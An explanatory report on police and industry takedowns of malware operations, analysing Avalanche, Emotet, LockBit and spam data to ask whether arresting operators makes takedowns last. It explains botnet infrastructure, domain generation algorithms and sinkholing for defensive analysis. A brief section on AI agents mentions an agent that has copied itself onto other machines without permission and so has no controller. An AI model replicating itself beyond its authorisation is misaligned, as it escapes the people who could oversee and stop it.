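# Arresting Operators in Malware Takedowns, and Containing AI Agents That Have No Operator

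## What is a malware takedown, and who can be arrested in one?

Malware is software that works against the owner of the machine it runs on. A botnet is a network of infected computers or other devices controlled by someone other than their owners. Criminals use botnets to send spam, steal passwords, flood websites with traffic and install more malware, including ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. A takedown is a coordinated action by police, companies or both to stop a malware operation. *Botnet business models, takedown attempts, and the darkweb market* (Georgoulias, Pedersen and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 28 of the most notable attempts between 2008 and 2021, and attempts have not become less frequent since.

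In November 2026, police in nine countries, working with the European Union's police agency Europol, took 235 servers and 257 domains from the people behind three malware services, Gootloader, CastleRAT and StealC. They also cleaned 681 infected websites and recovered more than six million stolen logins, according to Help Net Security's *Operation Endgame malware takedown turns up over 6 million stolen logins* (2026). Europol reported no arrests (Infobae, *Desmantelan redes de malware que robaban contraseñas*, 2026). The same campaign, Operation Endgame, had already struck StealC in June, and five months later police took another 102 StealC servers.

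Many people in the field would blame that kind of persistence on the lack of arrests. In *Marked for Disruption*, Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021) say the fundamental problem with takedowns is that operators who aren't prosecuted may revive the botnet and make it harder to take down next time. Georgoulias and colleagues give the same explanation for the return of Ramnit, a password-stealing botnet that police and companies cut off in 2015. Its operators stayed free, and it resurfaced a few months later. The claim under test is that arrests decide whether a takedown lasts.

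### The parts of a malware operation

Many malware operators depend on networks of infected machines, called botnets. In the simplest design, the machines take orders from a command-and-control server, a computer that the criminals run. In a peer-to-peer botnet, the machines pass orders to one another, and some botnets combine the two designs. Machines usually find their server through a domain name, because its owner can point it at a new computer when the old one goes offline. The spam botnet Grum instead relied on fixed numerical addresses written into the malware, which helped researchers locate its servers. The servers need a hosting company, and many criminals pay extra for "bulletproof" hosting from a provider that tolerates criminal customers.

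The operator is the person who keeps all this working, directs it and takes the proceeds. Operators often did not write the malware. According to Georgoulias and colleagues, a newcomer can buy or rent a finished botnet, or build one from a purchased kit that includes the program that infects machines and the program that runs the server. The developer may therefore be a supplier who has no direct contact with victims. Larger operations also employ administrators who maintain servers, staff who answer customers' questions, and people who advertise on criminal forums.

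Operators pay for hosting, domain names, software and wages, and many also pay other criminals a fee for each new machine infected (pay-per-install). Money launderers and the online marketplaces where operators sell their services take commissions. Operators make money either by exploiting the infected machines themselves, through bank fraud, extortion or cryptocurrency mining, or by charging customers per subscription, installation or attack. Pplware's *Europol ajudou EUA a desmantelar botnets* (2026) reports that American, German and Canadian authorities disrupted four botnets in March 2026 whose operators sold other criminals access to their infected devices, more than three million in all. In ransomware, the customer is typically an affiliate who carries out attacks with rented malware and shares the ransom with the operators.

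Takedowns have mostly targeted the infrastructure that malware runs on. Of the 28 attempts in the survey, 18 involved seizing or blocking domains, and only the case against the Mirai botnet used the criminals' forum profiles. The survey's table of methods doesn't include arrest, even for takedowns that were followed by one.

### Levers against servers and machines

The most direct method is to cut the malware's communications. A hosting company switches off the command-and-control servers, or other networks stop carrying the host's traffic. The infected machines then receive no new commands, which leaves the malware "effectively harmless", according to *Automatic Detection of Malware-Generated Domains with Recurrent Neural Models* (2017). But the machines remain infected, and the operator still has the domain names, the software and the money to rent another server. When internet companies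 disconnected the hosting provider McColo in 2008, spam fell by as much as two thirds. It returned to normal as botnets moved to other hosts, according to *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013).

Police can also take over the servers and keep them running. This gives them the list of victims and often lets them send commands to the infected machines, as in the 2021 Emotet operation. The criminals lose the botnet, which may have taken years to build, but they keep their code, their knowledge of how to build another, and any customers who still trust them.

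Sinkholing redirects infected machines to a server that defenders run. Defenders need control of the domain names to do this to a centralised botnet. For a peer-to-peer botnet, they have to feed the machines false lists of peers that lead to the defenders' computers. In August 2026, authorities led by the United States used a similar method against Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet that at its peak gave its operator access to up to a million machines. The action disabled the operator's command channel, according to The Brussels Times' *Years-long Europol-backed effort dismantles global botnet controlling 1m devices* (2026).

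A sinkhole shows defenders which machines are infected, but it works only while they control the domain names. The operator of Mariposa, a botnet of Spanish origin, got his domains back by bribing an employee of the company that had registered them, then gave the infected machines new domains to contact. Spanish police were able to arrest him because he mistakenly connected to his server without the software that hid his location.

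### Domain generation algorithms

If malware uses a fixed list of domain names, defenders can extract the list and seize every name on it. Malware authors responded with the domain generation algorithm, code that computes a new list of names every day, typically from the date. The criminals run the same code, so they know each day's list in advance. Defenders have to control every name on the list, because the criminals need to register only one or two.

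The Conficker worm spread to millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *Conficker C Analysis*, found that its third version computed 50,000 domain names a day, and that each infected machine picked 500 of them at random and tried each once. Suppose there are a million infected machines and the owner registers a single name. The chance that a given machine tries it that day is 500/50,000, or 1%, so about 10,000 machines make contact. If the owner registers one new name every day, the share of machines that have made contact at least once is 1 − 0.99³⁰, about 26%, after thirty days, and about 63% after a hundred. This assumes that every machine is online every day, so it somewhat overstates the share. One contact is enough, because the machine can then download a new program. Symantec published a similar simulation, with one registered name a day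 as its default, and reached a similar conclusion about the benefit to the owner of waiting.

Defenders must block about 18 million names a year across 110 top-level domains (endings such as .ca or .ch), most of which have their own registries. Each infected machine tries 500 of the day's 50,000 names, so if defenders miss 50 names and the owner registers them all, the owner regains control of 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or 39%, of the machines by the next morning. Conficker's first version used 250 names a day under five top-level domains, and the increase was probably a response to the blocking. In *Conficker Summary and Review*, Piscitello (2010) concluded that blocking names does not scale, and noted that some national registries would not block any without a court order.

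Blocking domain names in advance can still work. In 2020 Microsoft calculated about six million names that the Necurs botnet would generate over the following 25 months, and reported them to the registries so that nobody could register them. The coalition against Conficker disrupted the owners' communications but did not eradicate the worm. Infected machines accepted only programs that carried the owners' digital signature, so a defender who held one of the names could watch machines connect but could not send them a program to remove the worm.

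### Levers against property, money and people

Seizure means the legal or physical confiscation of servers, domains or money. It usually requires a warrant in each country where the property sits. It yields evidence, such as customer records, that switching off a server would not. But it leaves the operator free to rent new servers and register new domains. Wilde and Landi (2024) write in *Exploring Law Enforcement Hacking as a Tool Against Transnational Cyber Crime* that some groups rebuild quickly and cheaply, but that the downtime probably spares many potential victims.

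Cleaning removes the malware from victims' machines, so that neither the old operator nor anyone who takes over the botnet can use them. In 2011 the US Department of Justice got a court's permission to send the machines in the Coreflood botnet a command that disabled the malware, which it described as the first action of its kind in the country. Privacy advocates object to cleaning because it requires police to interfere with the computers of people who have done nothing wrong. Machines that police don't clean still carry the malware after its operators have lost control of it, which is called residual infection. Telepolis' *Ponad 17 mln zainfekowanych urządzeń. Padli łupem policji* explains that Dutch police took over a rented-out botnet of about 17 million devices and froze accounts linked to the group, but the devices stayed infected until their owners cleaned them.

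Blocking payments targets the profit that motivates people to run botnets. In the June 2026 round against StealC and two other malware services, authorities restricted criminal cryptocurrency worth more than €41 million, according to The Brussels Times' *€41m crypto frozen in operation targeting ‘cybercrime-as-a-service’ networks* (2026). Georgoulias and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers identified the PayPal accounts of booters, websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, and PayPal closed the accounts. Fewer booters stayed available, and booters lost customers. Blocking payments doesn't affect the malware itself, and an operator can recover by finding another way to collect money.

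Arresting an operator removes that person and whatever they alone know or hold, but it leaves the infected machines, the code and any colleagues still at large. If the suspect is abroad, police also need the cooperation of the government there. Wilde and Landi report that even where countries have a treaty on legal assistance, arrest and extradition can take months or years and may never happen.

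When suspects are out of reach, governments can use indictments and sanctions. An indictment is a formal criminal charge that publicly names the accused and puts him at risk of arrest if he travels to a country that would hand him over. Sanctions forbid people and companies in the sanctioning country from doing business with the person named, which can make it illegal for victims to pay a ransomware group. Either measure may frighten off partners and customers, but the person named remains free and usually keeps his computer.

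### Which people get arrested

Police announcements often give a number of arrests without saying who the people were, and the difference matters a great deal.

Arresting the leader should do the most damage, since the leader decides what the operation does, controls the money and has the reputation that brings in customers. But the effect also depends on who else can control the malware. In a botnet built like Conficker, whoever has the private signing key can command the machines. If the arrested leader had the only copy, no one still free can command the botnet, but a deputy who also has the key can keep the operation running.

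Arresting a developer stops new versions of the malware. The current version keeps running, but it should become less effective as antivirus companies learn to recognise it. If the developer sold kits, each buyer still has a copy. A system administrator is easier to replace than a developer but knows the server locations and passwords, so the arrest may be useful mostly for what police learn from it. Arresting an affiliate removes one of the customers who carry out attacks but leaves the operators in place. Police also arrest money launderers, which makes the proceeds harder to spend, and people who buy attacks.

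Headline figures can obscure who was arrested and for what. In November 2025, a round of Operation Endgame targeted the password stealer Rhadamanthys, the remote-control program Venom RAT and the botnet Elysium. Authorities reported taking down more than 1,025 servers and making an arrest in Greece, according to The Hacker News' *Operation Endgame Dismantles Rhadamanthys, Venom RAT, and Elysium Botnet in Global Crackdown* (2025). The man arrested was the main suspect behind Venom RAT only. In April 2026, an international action against booters led to four arrests and more than 75,000 warnings to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The count does not show whether the four ran booters or only paid for attacks.

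### When a takedown counts as lasting

Wilde and Landi note that there is no standard measure of a takedown's success. Here, a takedown is a lasting success if the targeted operation has not regained a comparable scale twelve months later. Results at 24 months are also given where they are known. The choice of cut-off can change the verdict. European officials who took part in the Emotet operation told Wilde and Landi that they had expected the group to rebuild within months, so they counted it as a success when this took almost a year. The takedown would also count as a success with a six-month cut-off, but at twelve months the answer depends on how large the revived botnet was.

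The choice of measure matters just as much. Nadji and colleagues judged takedowns by counting how often computers looked up a botnet's domain names before and after. By this measure, the 2011 takedown of the spam botnet Kelihos looked completely successful, because lookups of the targeted names stopped that day, but new variants emerged soon afterwards.

Tracking the owners can give a third answer to whether a takedown lasted. Ife and colleagues record that police arrested one operator of the bank-fraud malware Dridex in 2015, while British police sinkholed its servers. In June 2026 Europol linked another malware service, SocGholish, to Evil Corp, the Russian group it holds responsible for Dridex. Someone interested in crime as a whole would instead ask, as with McColo, whether the world's spam went down and stayed down. The twelve-month definition covers only the targeted operation, so a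 takedown can count as lasting even if the owners have moved to other malware, and their later activity has to be checked separately.

### AI agents and controllers

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line or a browser. Its controller is the person or organisation that directs it and could be made to stop it. A criminal who rents a server and uses an agent to break into companies' computers is a controller, and police can arrest him like any other operator. An agent that has copied itself onto other machines without permission may have no controller.

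## What followed the Avalanche, Emotet and LockBit operations?

Police in several countries took down the botnet-hosting service Avalanche in November 2016, the Emotet botnet in January 2021 and the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024. They seized servers and arrested people in all three cases, but the alleged leaders all stayed at large for at least a year. Avalanche never returned, Emotet returned within ten months, and LockBit carried on in a weaker form. The arrest of a leader therefore can't explain these differences.

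### Avalanche

Avalanche was a hosting service that criminals rented to run their botnets, and it carried more than 20 families of malware. It was hard to block because it used double fast flux, in which the operators kept changing both the internet addresses behind their domain names and the addresses of the name servers, the computers that tell a visitor where a name leads. The addresses belonged to intermediate machines that passed traffic on to the real servers, so blocking any one of them achieved little. The malware families also used domain generation algorithms.

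Prosecutors in Verden and police in Lüneburg, Germany, investigated for four years before the Avalanche raids. CircleID's *‘Avalanche’ Network Dismantled in an International Cyber Operation* reprints the official damage estimate of about €6 million from attacks on online banking in Germany and hundreds of millions worldwide, though the police said the worldwide figure was hard to calculate. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit that runs sinkholes and warns network owners about infections, gave technical help. Its *Avalanche* (2016) lists five arrests, 37 searches and 39 seized servers. Hosting companies switched off another 221 servers after complaints, and defenders blocked or took over more than 800,000 domain names.

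Blocking the domain names took the most preparation. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, worked out which names the malware would generate over the following year. There were 832,000, or about 2,300 a day, under 60 top-level domains in 57 jurisdictions, according to Shadowserver Foundation's *Avalanche 1,2,3…* (2018). The partners got court orders where the law allowed it and asked registries elsewhere to cooperate voluntarily. The coalition against Conficker had faced the same problem, but here the defenders blocked the names in advance, on the same day that police seized the servers.

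Police caught the alleged leader, a Russian named Gennady Kapkanov, but he went free because they had allegedly failed to file proper arrest records. KrebsOnSecurity (2018), a news site run by the journalist Brian Krebs, reported that he had allegedly shot at officers through his front door with a Kalashnikov and then tried to escape from his fourth-floor balcony. Ukrainian police found him in February 2018, after he had been free for almost 15 months. He was living in the city of Poltava, allegedly on a false passport.

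Avalanche did not come back in that time, so the takedown passes the twelve-month test, even though the network's alleged leader was at large. It also passes at 24 months. In December 2018 the Shadowserver Foundation wrote that the criminals still had no access to the malware they had run through the platform. The foundation ran the sinkhole and had an interest in calling it a success, but it was also in the best position to notice if someone else took control of the infected machines.

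The number of internet addresses contacting the sinkhole each day rose from about 100,000 in the first year after the takedown to about 1.3 million in the second, and was about 1.6 million in December 2018. The foundation also gives a figure of 2.5 million a day for the second year, which may be a peak. In November 2017 the FBI and Microsoft finished a separate investigation into Andromeda, a large botnet that spread more than 80 other malware families, and the partners added all of its domain names to the Avalanche sinkhole, so the increase doesn't mean that criminals were infecting more machines. Police in Belarus arrested a suspect at the same time. Addresses are only a rough guide to the number of machines, since a whole office can share one address and a laptop can use several in a day.

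Machines stayed infected, and the foundation called the decline in their number "disappointingly slow", so the defenders had to keep renewing their control of the domain names. They took 840,000 names for the second year and 854,000 for the third, and over three years they blocked or took over more than 2.4 million. German courts could not issue orders for the third year, so the American authorities got them, and the foundation had to approach registries for 78 top-level domains.

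In 2017 the defenders could not buy one Russian domain name that Andromeda used, because it had been withdrawn from sale. The name went back on sale in August 2018, and the foundation bought it. More than two million addresses began to connect to it. If Andromeda's owners had bought the name first, they would probably have regained contact with those machines nine months after losing them. That autumn the foundation lost the name for some weeks because of a mistaken complaint in Russia.

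In May 2019, American prosecutors announced charges against ten suspects over GozNym, a program that stole bank logins and whose users had rented Avalanche's hosting. GozNym had allegedly infected more than 41,000 computers in an attempt to steal $100 million. Five suspects were under arrest and five were at large, according to Shadowserver Foundation's *Goznym Indictments* (2019). American prosecutors said that Ukraine was prosecuting Kapkanov separately for hosting the group. Avalanche had been offline for two and a half years by then, so these arrests can't be the reason it didn't return, but they show that evidence from a takedown can lead to later arrests.

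The operation's lasting success was against the Avalanche platform, but some of the malware it had hosted moved elsewhere. Smoke Loader, which criminals use to install other malware, was among the malware families listed as using Avalanche in 2016, and police targeted it again in Operation Endgame in 2024.

### Emotet

Emotet began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank logins. By 2020 its operators mostly sold other criminals access to infected computers. They emailed infected Word documents, then let customers install other malware, such as the TrickBot botnet or the Ryuk ransomware, on the machines they controlled. The US Justice Department counted more than 1.6 million infected computers between April 2020 and January 2021.

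On 27 January 2021, authorities from eight countries announced that they had taken over Emotet's network from the inside. Emotet controlled infected machines through layers of servers, and police had reached the top layer, much of it in the Netherlands and Germany. They then used Emotet's own update system to send a new version of the program to every infected machine that connected. This version contacted only police servers and was set to uninstall itself on 25 April. The uninstall removed only Emotet, so the three-month wait gave companies time to look for other malware that Emotet had let in.

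Ukrainian police arrested two people who, they said, had kept Emotet's servers and other infrastructure running, which makes them system administrators rather than leaders of the business. The police also said they had identified other members of the group and planned to detain them, but no leader was arrested afterwards. In 2024 the police forces behind Operation Endgame were still asking the public for information about Emotet's alleged mastermind, a man who called himself Odd.

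Emotet had not returned six months after its takedown. In mid-November 2021, researchers noticed that machines infected with TrickBot, which had survived a takedown attempt in 2020, were downloading a new version of Emotet. For years, Emotet had been the one installing TrickBot on its victims' machines. The new version reused much of the old code but changed the encryption that protected its communications. Someone who had the original source code was evidently still free and working.

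The takedown had a lasting effect on the number of machines Emotet's operators controlled, but a year later they were again reaching as many organisations as before. In *Emotet Redux* (2022), Black Lotus Labs, the research unit of the network company Lumen, counted about 130,000 infected machines between November 2021 and March 2022. That is about 8% of the number before the takedown, although the two counts cover periods of different length. The security company Check Point, which estimates how many of its customers' networks encounter each kind of malware, found Emotet at 6% of organisations worldwide in January 2022, the same as in January 2021. The two results are compatible because Check Point's method also picks up attacks that fail.

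At 24 months Emotet was quiet. Its operators had paused for several months in 2022, sent a burst of email in November, and stopped again. Their last spam campaigns ran in March and April 2023. No arrest explains this. A likelier cause is that in 2022 Microsoft began to block macros, small programs embedded in Office documents, in files that come from the internet. Emotet had depended on macros, and its operators had less success with other file types, such as Windows shortcuts and OneNote notebooks. They may also have found better-paid work, but outsiders have no good way to tell.

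### LockBit

LockBit's operators supplied the ransomware, a control panel for managing attacks, and a leak site where they published data stolen from victims who refused to pay. Affiliates did the break-ins. The operators generally kept 20% of each ransom, according to LeMagIT's *Cronos*. Researchers measure ransomware groups mainly by counting the victims named on leak sites. These counts are rough because they miss victims who pay quickly and because a group can post old or invented names.

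Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2026) attributes 20–30% of all victims posted before the takedown to LockBit, more than to any other group. Two LockBit affiliates were already in custody by then. Canadian police had arrested Mikhail Vasiliev in 2022 and American authorities had arrested Ruslan Astamirov in 2023, and the U.S. Department of Justice announced that both later pleaded guilty. LockBit had nearly 200 affiliates, so it could easily absorb the loss of two, and it remained the largest group throughout.

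In February 2024, Britain's National Crime Agency, the FBI, Europol and other partners carried out Operation Cronos against LockBit, seizing its leak site, control panels and source code. They also took down the servers behind StealBit, LockBit's tool for copying victims' data, froze more than 200 cryptocurrency accounts and obtained about 1,000 keys that might unlock victims' files, according to the internet security company Akamai. Police in Poland and Ukraine arrested two people. The group's administrator, known online as LockBitSupp, blamed his own laziness in not updating the software on his servers. He had a new leak site running within days.

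Cronos stood out for attacking LockBit's reputation. The police kept the group's leak site online and used its format, including the countdown clocks, to publish the group's secrets. Affiliates who logged in found a message telling them that the police had their details. According to the FBI account summarised in SC Media's *Operation Cronos dismantled LockBit ransomware group by undermining affiliate trust* (2026), the police exposed nearly 200 affiliates and showed that LockBit had broken its promises to provide anonymity and delete stolen data. The evidence about stolen data was aimed at victims, who have little reason to pay a group that keeps their data anyway. A Europol official said at the press conference that the operation was "severely damaging their capabilities but also their credibility" (Fortune, 2024).

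In May 2024 the United States charged Dmitry Khoroshev, a Russian citizen, as the person behind the name LockBitSupp, and the American, British and Australian governments sanctioned him. He remains free. American prosecutors also alleged that after the takedown he had contacted the police and offered his help in exchange for the identities of his competitors. If affiliates believed this allegation, it was probably as damaging as the charges.

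The arrests continued. In August 2024 Israeli police arrested Rostislav Panev, a dual Russian and Israeli national, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Dual Russian And Israeli National As Developer Of Lockbit Ransomware*. He had allegedly written code for LockBit from 2019 until the takedown. Investigators found login details for a store of LockBit source code on his computer, and messages he had exchanged with Khoroshev, according to SC Media's *US extradites alleged LockBit developer*. In October 2024 Europol announced more arrests, including that of a man in Spain who ran bulletproof hosting for the group.

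LockBit's activity dropped at first. Britain's National Crime Agency reported in May 2024 that the number of active affiliates had fallen from 194 to 69 and that monthly attacks in the United Kingdom had fallen by 73%. The agency was reporting on its own takedown. Trend Micro, a security company that had helped the police, also found that the operation had hurt LockBit more than the group admitted. LockBit posted many victims on its site that spring, but the agency said the group was padding the list with victims from before the takedown and attacks by other criminals.

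Twelve months after Cronos, LockBit had launched a fourth version but had not regained its old position. In May 2025 unknown people defaced its affiliates' control panels and published a copy of the group's internal database, which the incident-response firm Arete dated to 29 April. The database listed 75 users of the panel, with their passwords in plain text. This second attack involved no arrests. LockBit was among several prominent groups that stopped posting victims in the second quarter of 2025, according to Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025). By the definition used here, Cronos was a lasting success.

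The results at 24 months are less clear. LockBit released version 5.0 in September 2025 and charged new affiliates about $500 in bitcoin to join. It posted 79 victims in the last quarter of 2025 and 163 in the first quarter of 2026, which made it the fourth-largest group. Check Point Research counted 2,122 victims across all groups in that quarter, so LockBit's share was about 7.7%, roughly a third of what it had been. But the total had more than doubled from 977 in the first quarter of 2024. A 20–30% share of that earlier total would have been 195 to 293 victims. By this rough measure, LockBit had regained more than half of its old volume, and perhaps as much as four fifths.

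Whether that counts as "comparable scale" is debatable, and the number may overstate the group's strength. More than half of the 163 victims appeared in January, probably because affiliates had saved up break-ins for the relaunch. Another 33 appeared in February and 45 in March. Check Point Research also cautioned that some of the claims might be recycled or invented.

The recovery didn't last. GuidePoint Security's *GRIT Q2 2026 Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights* (2026) attributes about 5% of the second quarter's 2,279 victims to LockBit, or some 114, though its count differs from Check Point's. Davison's *Ransomware reaches record highs in Q3* (2026), which uses Check Point's figures, reports that LockBit posted fewer victims in each successive quarter of 2026 and fell out of the top ten in the third. That quarter set a record for ransomware as a whole, with 2,830 victims. November set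 a monthly record of 1,122 claimed attacks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Attacks Hit Record Monthly High in November* (2026). The magazine did not name LockBit among the leading groups or the newcomers, though LockBit may still have posted a few victims. LockBit, which the FBI's account describes as dismantled, was still operating two years later as a minor group in a much larger market.

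### How damage to a criminal brand works

A ransomware group's name is worth money because both affiliates and victims need to trust the group. Affiliates choose which group to work with, and need to trust that the operators will pay them their share and keep their identities secret. Victims have to believe that paying will get their files back and keep their data private. Check Point Research notes that the larger groups invest in working decryption tools because their income depends on that belief.

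LockBit's history suggests that its name mattered more than its software. In September 2022 a disgruntled developer published the program that generates LockBit's ransomware, and other groups soon used it for their own attacks, as LeMagIT describes. Although the encryption was now free, affiliates kept giving the operators a fifth of their ransoms through 2023, presumably for the platform, the reputation and the help with negotiations. Police can copy and expose those things more easily than they can arrest operators in Russia.

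Ransomware groups can also collapse from a loss of trust, without police action. RansomHub was one of the most active groups until the middle of 2025, when relations between its administrators and affiliates broke down. The affiliates left for competitors and the operators abandoned their servers. GuidePoint Security found no confirmed police action behind the collapse. Among the defunct groups it tracks, GuidePoint found that the most consistent signs before the end were departing affiliates, abandoned infrastructure and internal disputes. However, police pressure may cause these departures and disputes without outsiders seeing it, which weakens the evidence that groups collapse on their own.

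Criminals have started to attack each other's reputations too. In September 2026 a group called ShinyHunters reportedly broke into the leak site of Cl0p, another extortion group, defaced it and demanded money and a public apology (Help Net Security, *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, 2026). If Cl0p's activity drops sharply in 2027 while its members remain free, that will be further evidence that embarrassment alone can seriously damage a group. Cl0p may be less vulnerable to embarrassment than LockBit because it relies much less on outside affiliates.

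This approach works only on operations that need strangers to trust them. Emotet did not need that trust, because its victims had never heard of it when they opened the email, and its customers were a few established gangs who could judge the product themselves.

### What did the work in each case

Kapkanov's arrest can't be why Avalanche stayed down, since he was free during the months when a rebuild was most likely. But he was a fugitive, and hiding may have made it hard for him to rent servers and reassure customers. The other arrests may also have mattered. The official announcement gave the number of people arrested but not their roles. If they included the engineers who kept the system of changing addresses running, the arrests did much more to keep Avalanche down than Kapkanov's escape suggests.

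The domain seizures explain why the old infected machines stayed out of reach, but not why nobody built a second Avalanche. The court orders covered only the names that existing malware would generate, so new malware with a new algorithm could have run on new servers. Perhaps former customers no longer wanted to pay for a service sold as safe from police takedown. Case files on the arrested suspects, and posts by former customers on criminal forums, would help to settle the question. The outside evidence supports only the conclusion that technical disruption was enough to keep the existing botnets down for two years, and the reason no successor appeared is unknown.

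The evidence is better for Emotet. The two arrests did not prevent its return, and the technical operation probably accounts for most of the delay. The mass uninstall left Emotet's operators with no infected machines to restart from, so they had to use TrickBot's. By contrast, the 2020 attempt to take down TrickBot left its operators with enough infected machines to help Emotet a year later. The arrests may still have slowed Emotet's return, since the group had lost two people who knew how its servers worked. A record of when the operators started rebuilding would help explain the delay. If they began writing the new version in February 2021 and needed nine months, the obstacle was technical. If they did nothing until the autumn, they may have been waiting out of fear of arrest.

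The causes of LockBit's decline are the hardest to separate because the police used every method at once. The arrests of two affiliates before Cronos had no visible effect on the group's size. Seizing the servers took its leak site down for only a few days, yet the decline lasted for more than a year. Panev's arrest deprived the group of an alleged developer, but LockBit released a new version 13 months later. Its silence in the second quarter of 2025 came around the time of a leak that involved no police action. This sequence suggests that lost trust was the main cause. Researchers cited by Help Net Security similarly suggest that in 2026, affiliates who had moved to rivals had formed new partnerships and saw no reason to return.

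The victim counts fit a rival explanation from GuidePoint Security, which thinks sanctions significantly limit what the group can earn from American victims. Before the takedown, more than half of LockBit's victims were American. In the first quarter of 2026, about 21% were, or some 35 of the 163, which leaves about 128 in other countries. By the rough baseline above, LockBit used to post fewer than 98 to 146 non-American victims a quarter. So its volume outside the United States was back to roughly its old level, and most of the shortfall was in American victims.

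LockBit's losses were mainly in one country. Affiliates' loss of trust alone would probably have caused losses everywhere, so the pattern better fits sanctions or a decision by the operators to avoid the country most likely to pursue them. Check Point Research also leaves open the possibility that the new affiliates just happen to work in different parts of the world. The estimate is crude because it applies a long-run share to a single quarter, and because the rest of the market grew so much in the meantime that a group could keep its old volume and still lose market share.

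The police hold records that could settle much of this. The control panel they seized, and the one that leaked in 2025, show who was using LockBit and when. If exposure drove affiliates away, those the police identified by real name should have left sooner than those known only by a nickname. If sanctions drove them away, affiliates who specialised in American companies should have left first, whether or not the police had named them. Ransom negotiations from before and after May 2024 would show whether American victims stopped paying once Khoroshev was sanctioned.

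## Across many takedowns, did arrests go with lasting success?

In a rough count, takedowns with an arrest had lasting success somewhat more often than takedowns without one. The difference rests on a handful of cases, and its size depends on how one classifies Emotet and Dridex. The count draws on studies that looked beyond Avalanche, Emotet and LockBit to more of the several dozen takedowns since 2008. Some measured spam across the whole internet after each takedown, and others followed the targeted operations one at a time. None was designed to test the effect of arrests.

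### What twelve takedowns did to spam

The most detailed statistical evidence comes from Edwards, Hofmeyr and colleagues (2015), in *Analyzing and Modeling Longitudinal Security Data*. They used a spam trap, an internet domain whose email addresses nobody has published or used, so all the mail it receives is spam. Their data run from 2005 to 2014 and contain more than 127 billion messages from over 440 million internet addresses, which they traced to 260 internet providers in 60 countries. For each provider and week, they divided the number of addresses sending spam by the number of customers, and called this ratio "wickedness". Because botnets often send spam, the ratio roughly indicates what share of a provider's customers have an infected machine.

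Spam levels are so erratic that a simple comparison of before and after would mean little. At one provider in Pakistan, the ratio rose more than 800-fold in one week in 2011. Edwards and colleagues therefore fitted a regression, a formula that predicted each provider's ratio mostly from its ratio the week before, with small adjustments for factors such as national income and the provider's position in the network. They added a separate term for each takedown in each week, from the week it happened to six weeks later. Each term's coefficient shows how far spam that week departed from what the rest of the formula predicted.

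The formula uses logarithms, so adding coefficients is the same as multiplying their effects. If β₀ is the coefficient for the week of the takedown and β₁ to β₆ are the coefficients for the following weeks, the cumulative change is

exp(β₀ + β₁ + … + β₆) − 1

where exp is the exponential function. For example, coefficients of −0.2 in the first week and +0.1 in the second would give exp(−0.1) − 1, a fall of about 9.5%. The researchers set a coefficient to zero if it was not statistically significant.

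The table lists six of the 12 takedowns. The last column, calculated from the two before it, shows the effect of the later weeks alone.

| Takedown | Method | Change in first week | Change after six weeks | Effect of later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McColo, November 2008 | Disconnection of a hosting provider | −17.4% | +44.6% | × 1.75 |
| Bredolab, October 2010 | Seizure and arrest | −11.8% | −17.2% | × 0.94 |
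| Rustock, March 2011 | Seizure | −20.2% | −13.9% | × 1.08 |
| Kelihos, September 2011 | Disruption of communications | +6.4% | +31.6% | × 1.24 |
| Hermes-Carberp, June 2012 | Arrest | +21.4% | +9.0% | × 0.90 |
| Virut, January 2013 | Disruption of communications | −21.7% | +113.8% | × 2.73 |

After the McColo takedown, the spam ratio fell 17.4% in the first week, but by the end of the period it was 44.6% above its starting level. It must therefore have risen by about 75% after the first week (1.446/0.826 ≈ 1.75).

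Half of the 12 takedowns reduced spam in the first week, but only Bredolab, Rustock and Waledac still showed a reduction after six weeks, and Waledac's was just 3.5%. Bredolab and Rustock both involved the physical seizure of servers, and only Bredolab involved an arrest, but Rustock did almost as well. The Bredolab figure also includes any effect from the spam business Spamit.com closing itself down four weeks earlier, because the model can't separate overlapping effects.

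Hermes-Carberp is the only case of an arrest with no technical disruption, and spam was 9% higher six weeks afterwards. This is weak evidence against arrests because the effect of a single arrest can't be separated from other influences on spam. The data contain a spike in spam in mid-2012, and the researchers found that the general pattern of spam changed that June, the month of the arrest. Infected machines can also keep sending spam after an arrest if anyone else has access to the controls. The takedown of the Grum botnet also began four weeks after the arrest.

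A bigger difficulty is that Edwards and colleagues measured spam from all senders, not whether the targeted botnet survived. Hosting companies in Russia, Panama and the Netherlands switched off Grum's servers in July 2012. Its owners tried to set up replacements in Ukraine, but those soon went offline too. Georgoulias and colleagues treat this as the end of the botnet, yet the combined figure for Grum and Hermes-Carberp is a 49.4% rise in spam after six weeks. Rivals may have grown, or the rise may have had nothing to do with either action. Similarly, it would be unreasonable to conclude from the Virut figure that taking down one botnet doubled the world's spam.

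Edwards and colleagues found no significant changes after the sixth week and concluded that a takedown's effect lasts six weeks at most. But the coefficients measure changes from the week before. If a botnet never recovered, the coefficients would show a drop in the first weeks and no changes afterwards, so the absence of later changes is compatible with lasting success. The study can't show which of these takedowns passed the twelve-month test.

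The data have other limits. They come from a single trap, which the researchers acknowledge may have caught spam from only a few unsophisticated gangs. Until mid-2012 their trend matched data from Spamhaus, a non-profit that tracks spam and malicious servers. After that, Spamhaus recorded a brief rise while the trap recorded a continuing fall, so the rows for Hermes-Carberp and Virut come from the least reliable years. Results also varied by country. Six weeks after the Bredolab takedown, spam-sending had fallen worldwide but nearly doubled in the Czech Republic.

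The researchers concluded that other measures probably drove the long decline in spam from late 2010. Candidates include better filtering and a change in Visa's rules after a 2011 study showed that a handful of banks processed most payments to spammers. If spam was falling anyway, a takedown during the decline could look effective even if it did little.

### What happened to the targeted botnets

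The survey of 28 takedowns by Georgoulias and colleagues comes closer to answering the question because it follows named botnets, but it reports an arrest in only one case, that of Mariposa's operator. The FBI identified the people responsible for Mirai by comparing their forum accounts with their posts on sites such as LinkedIn. The survey doesn't mention arrests in most other cases, including several where police did arrest someone, such as Avalanche and Emotet, so it can't be used to compare takedowns with and without arrests.

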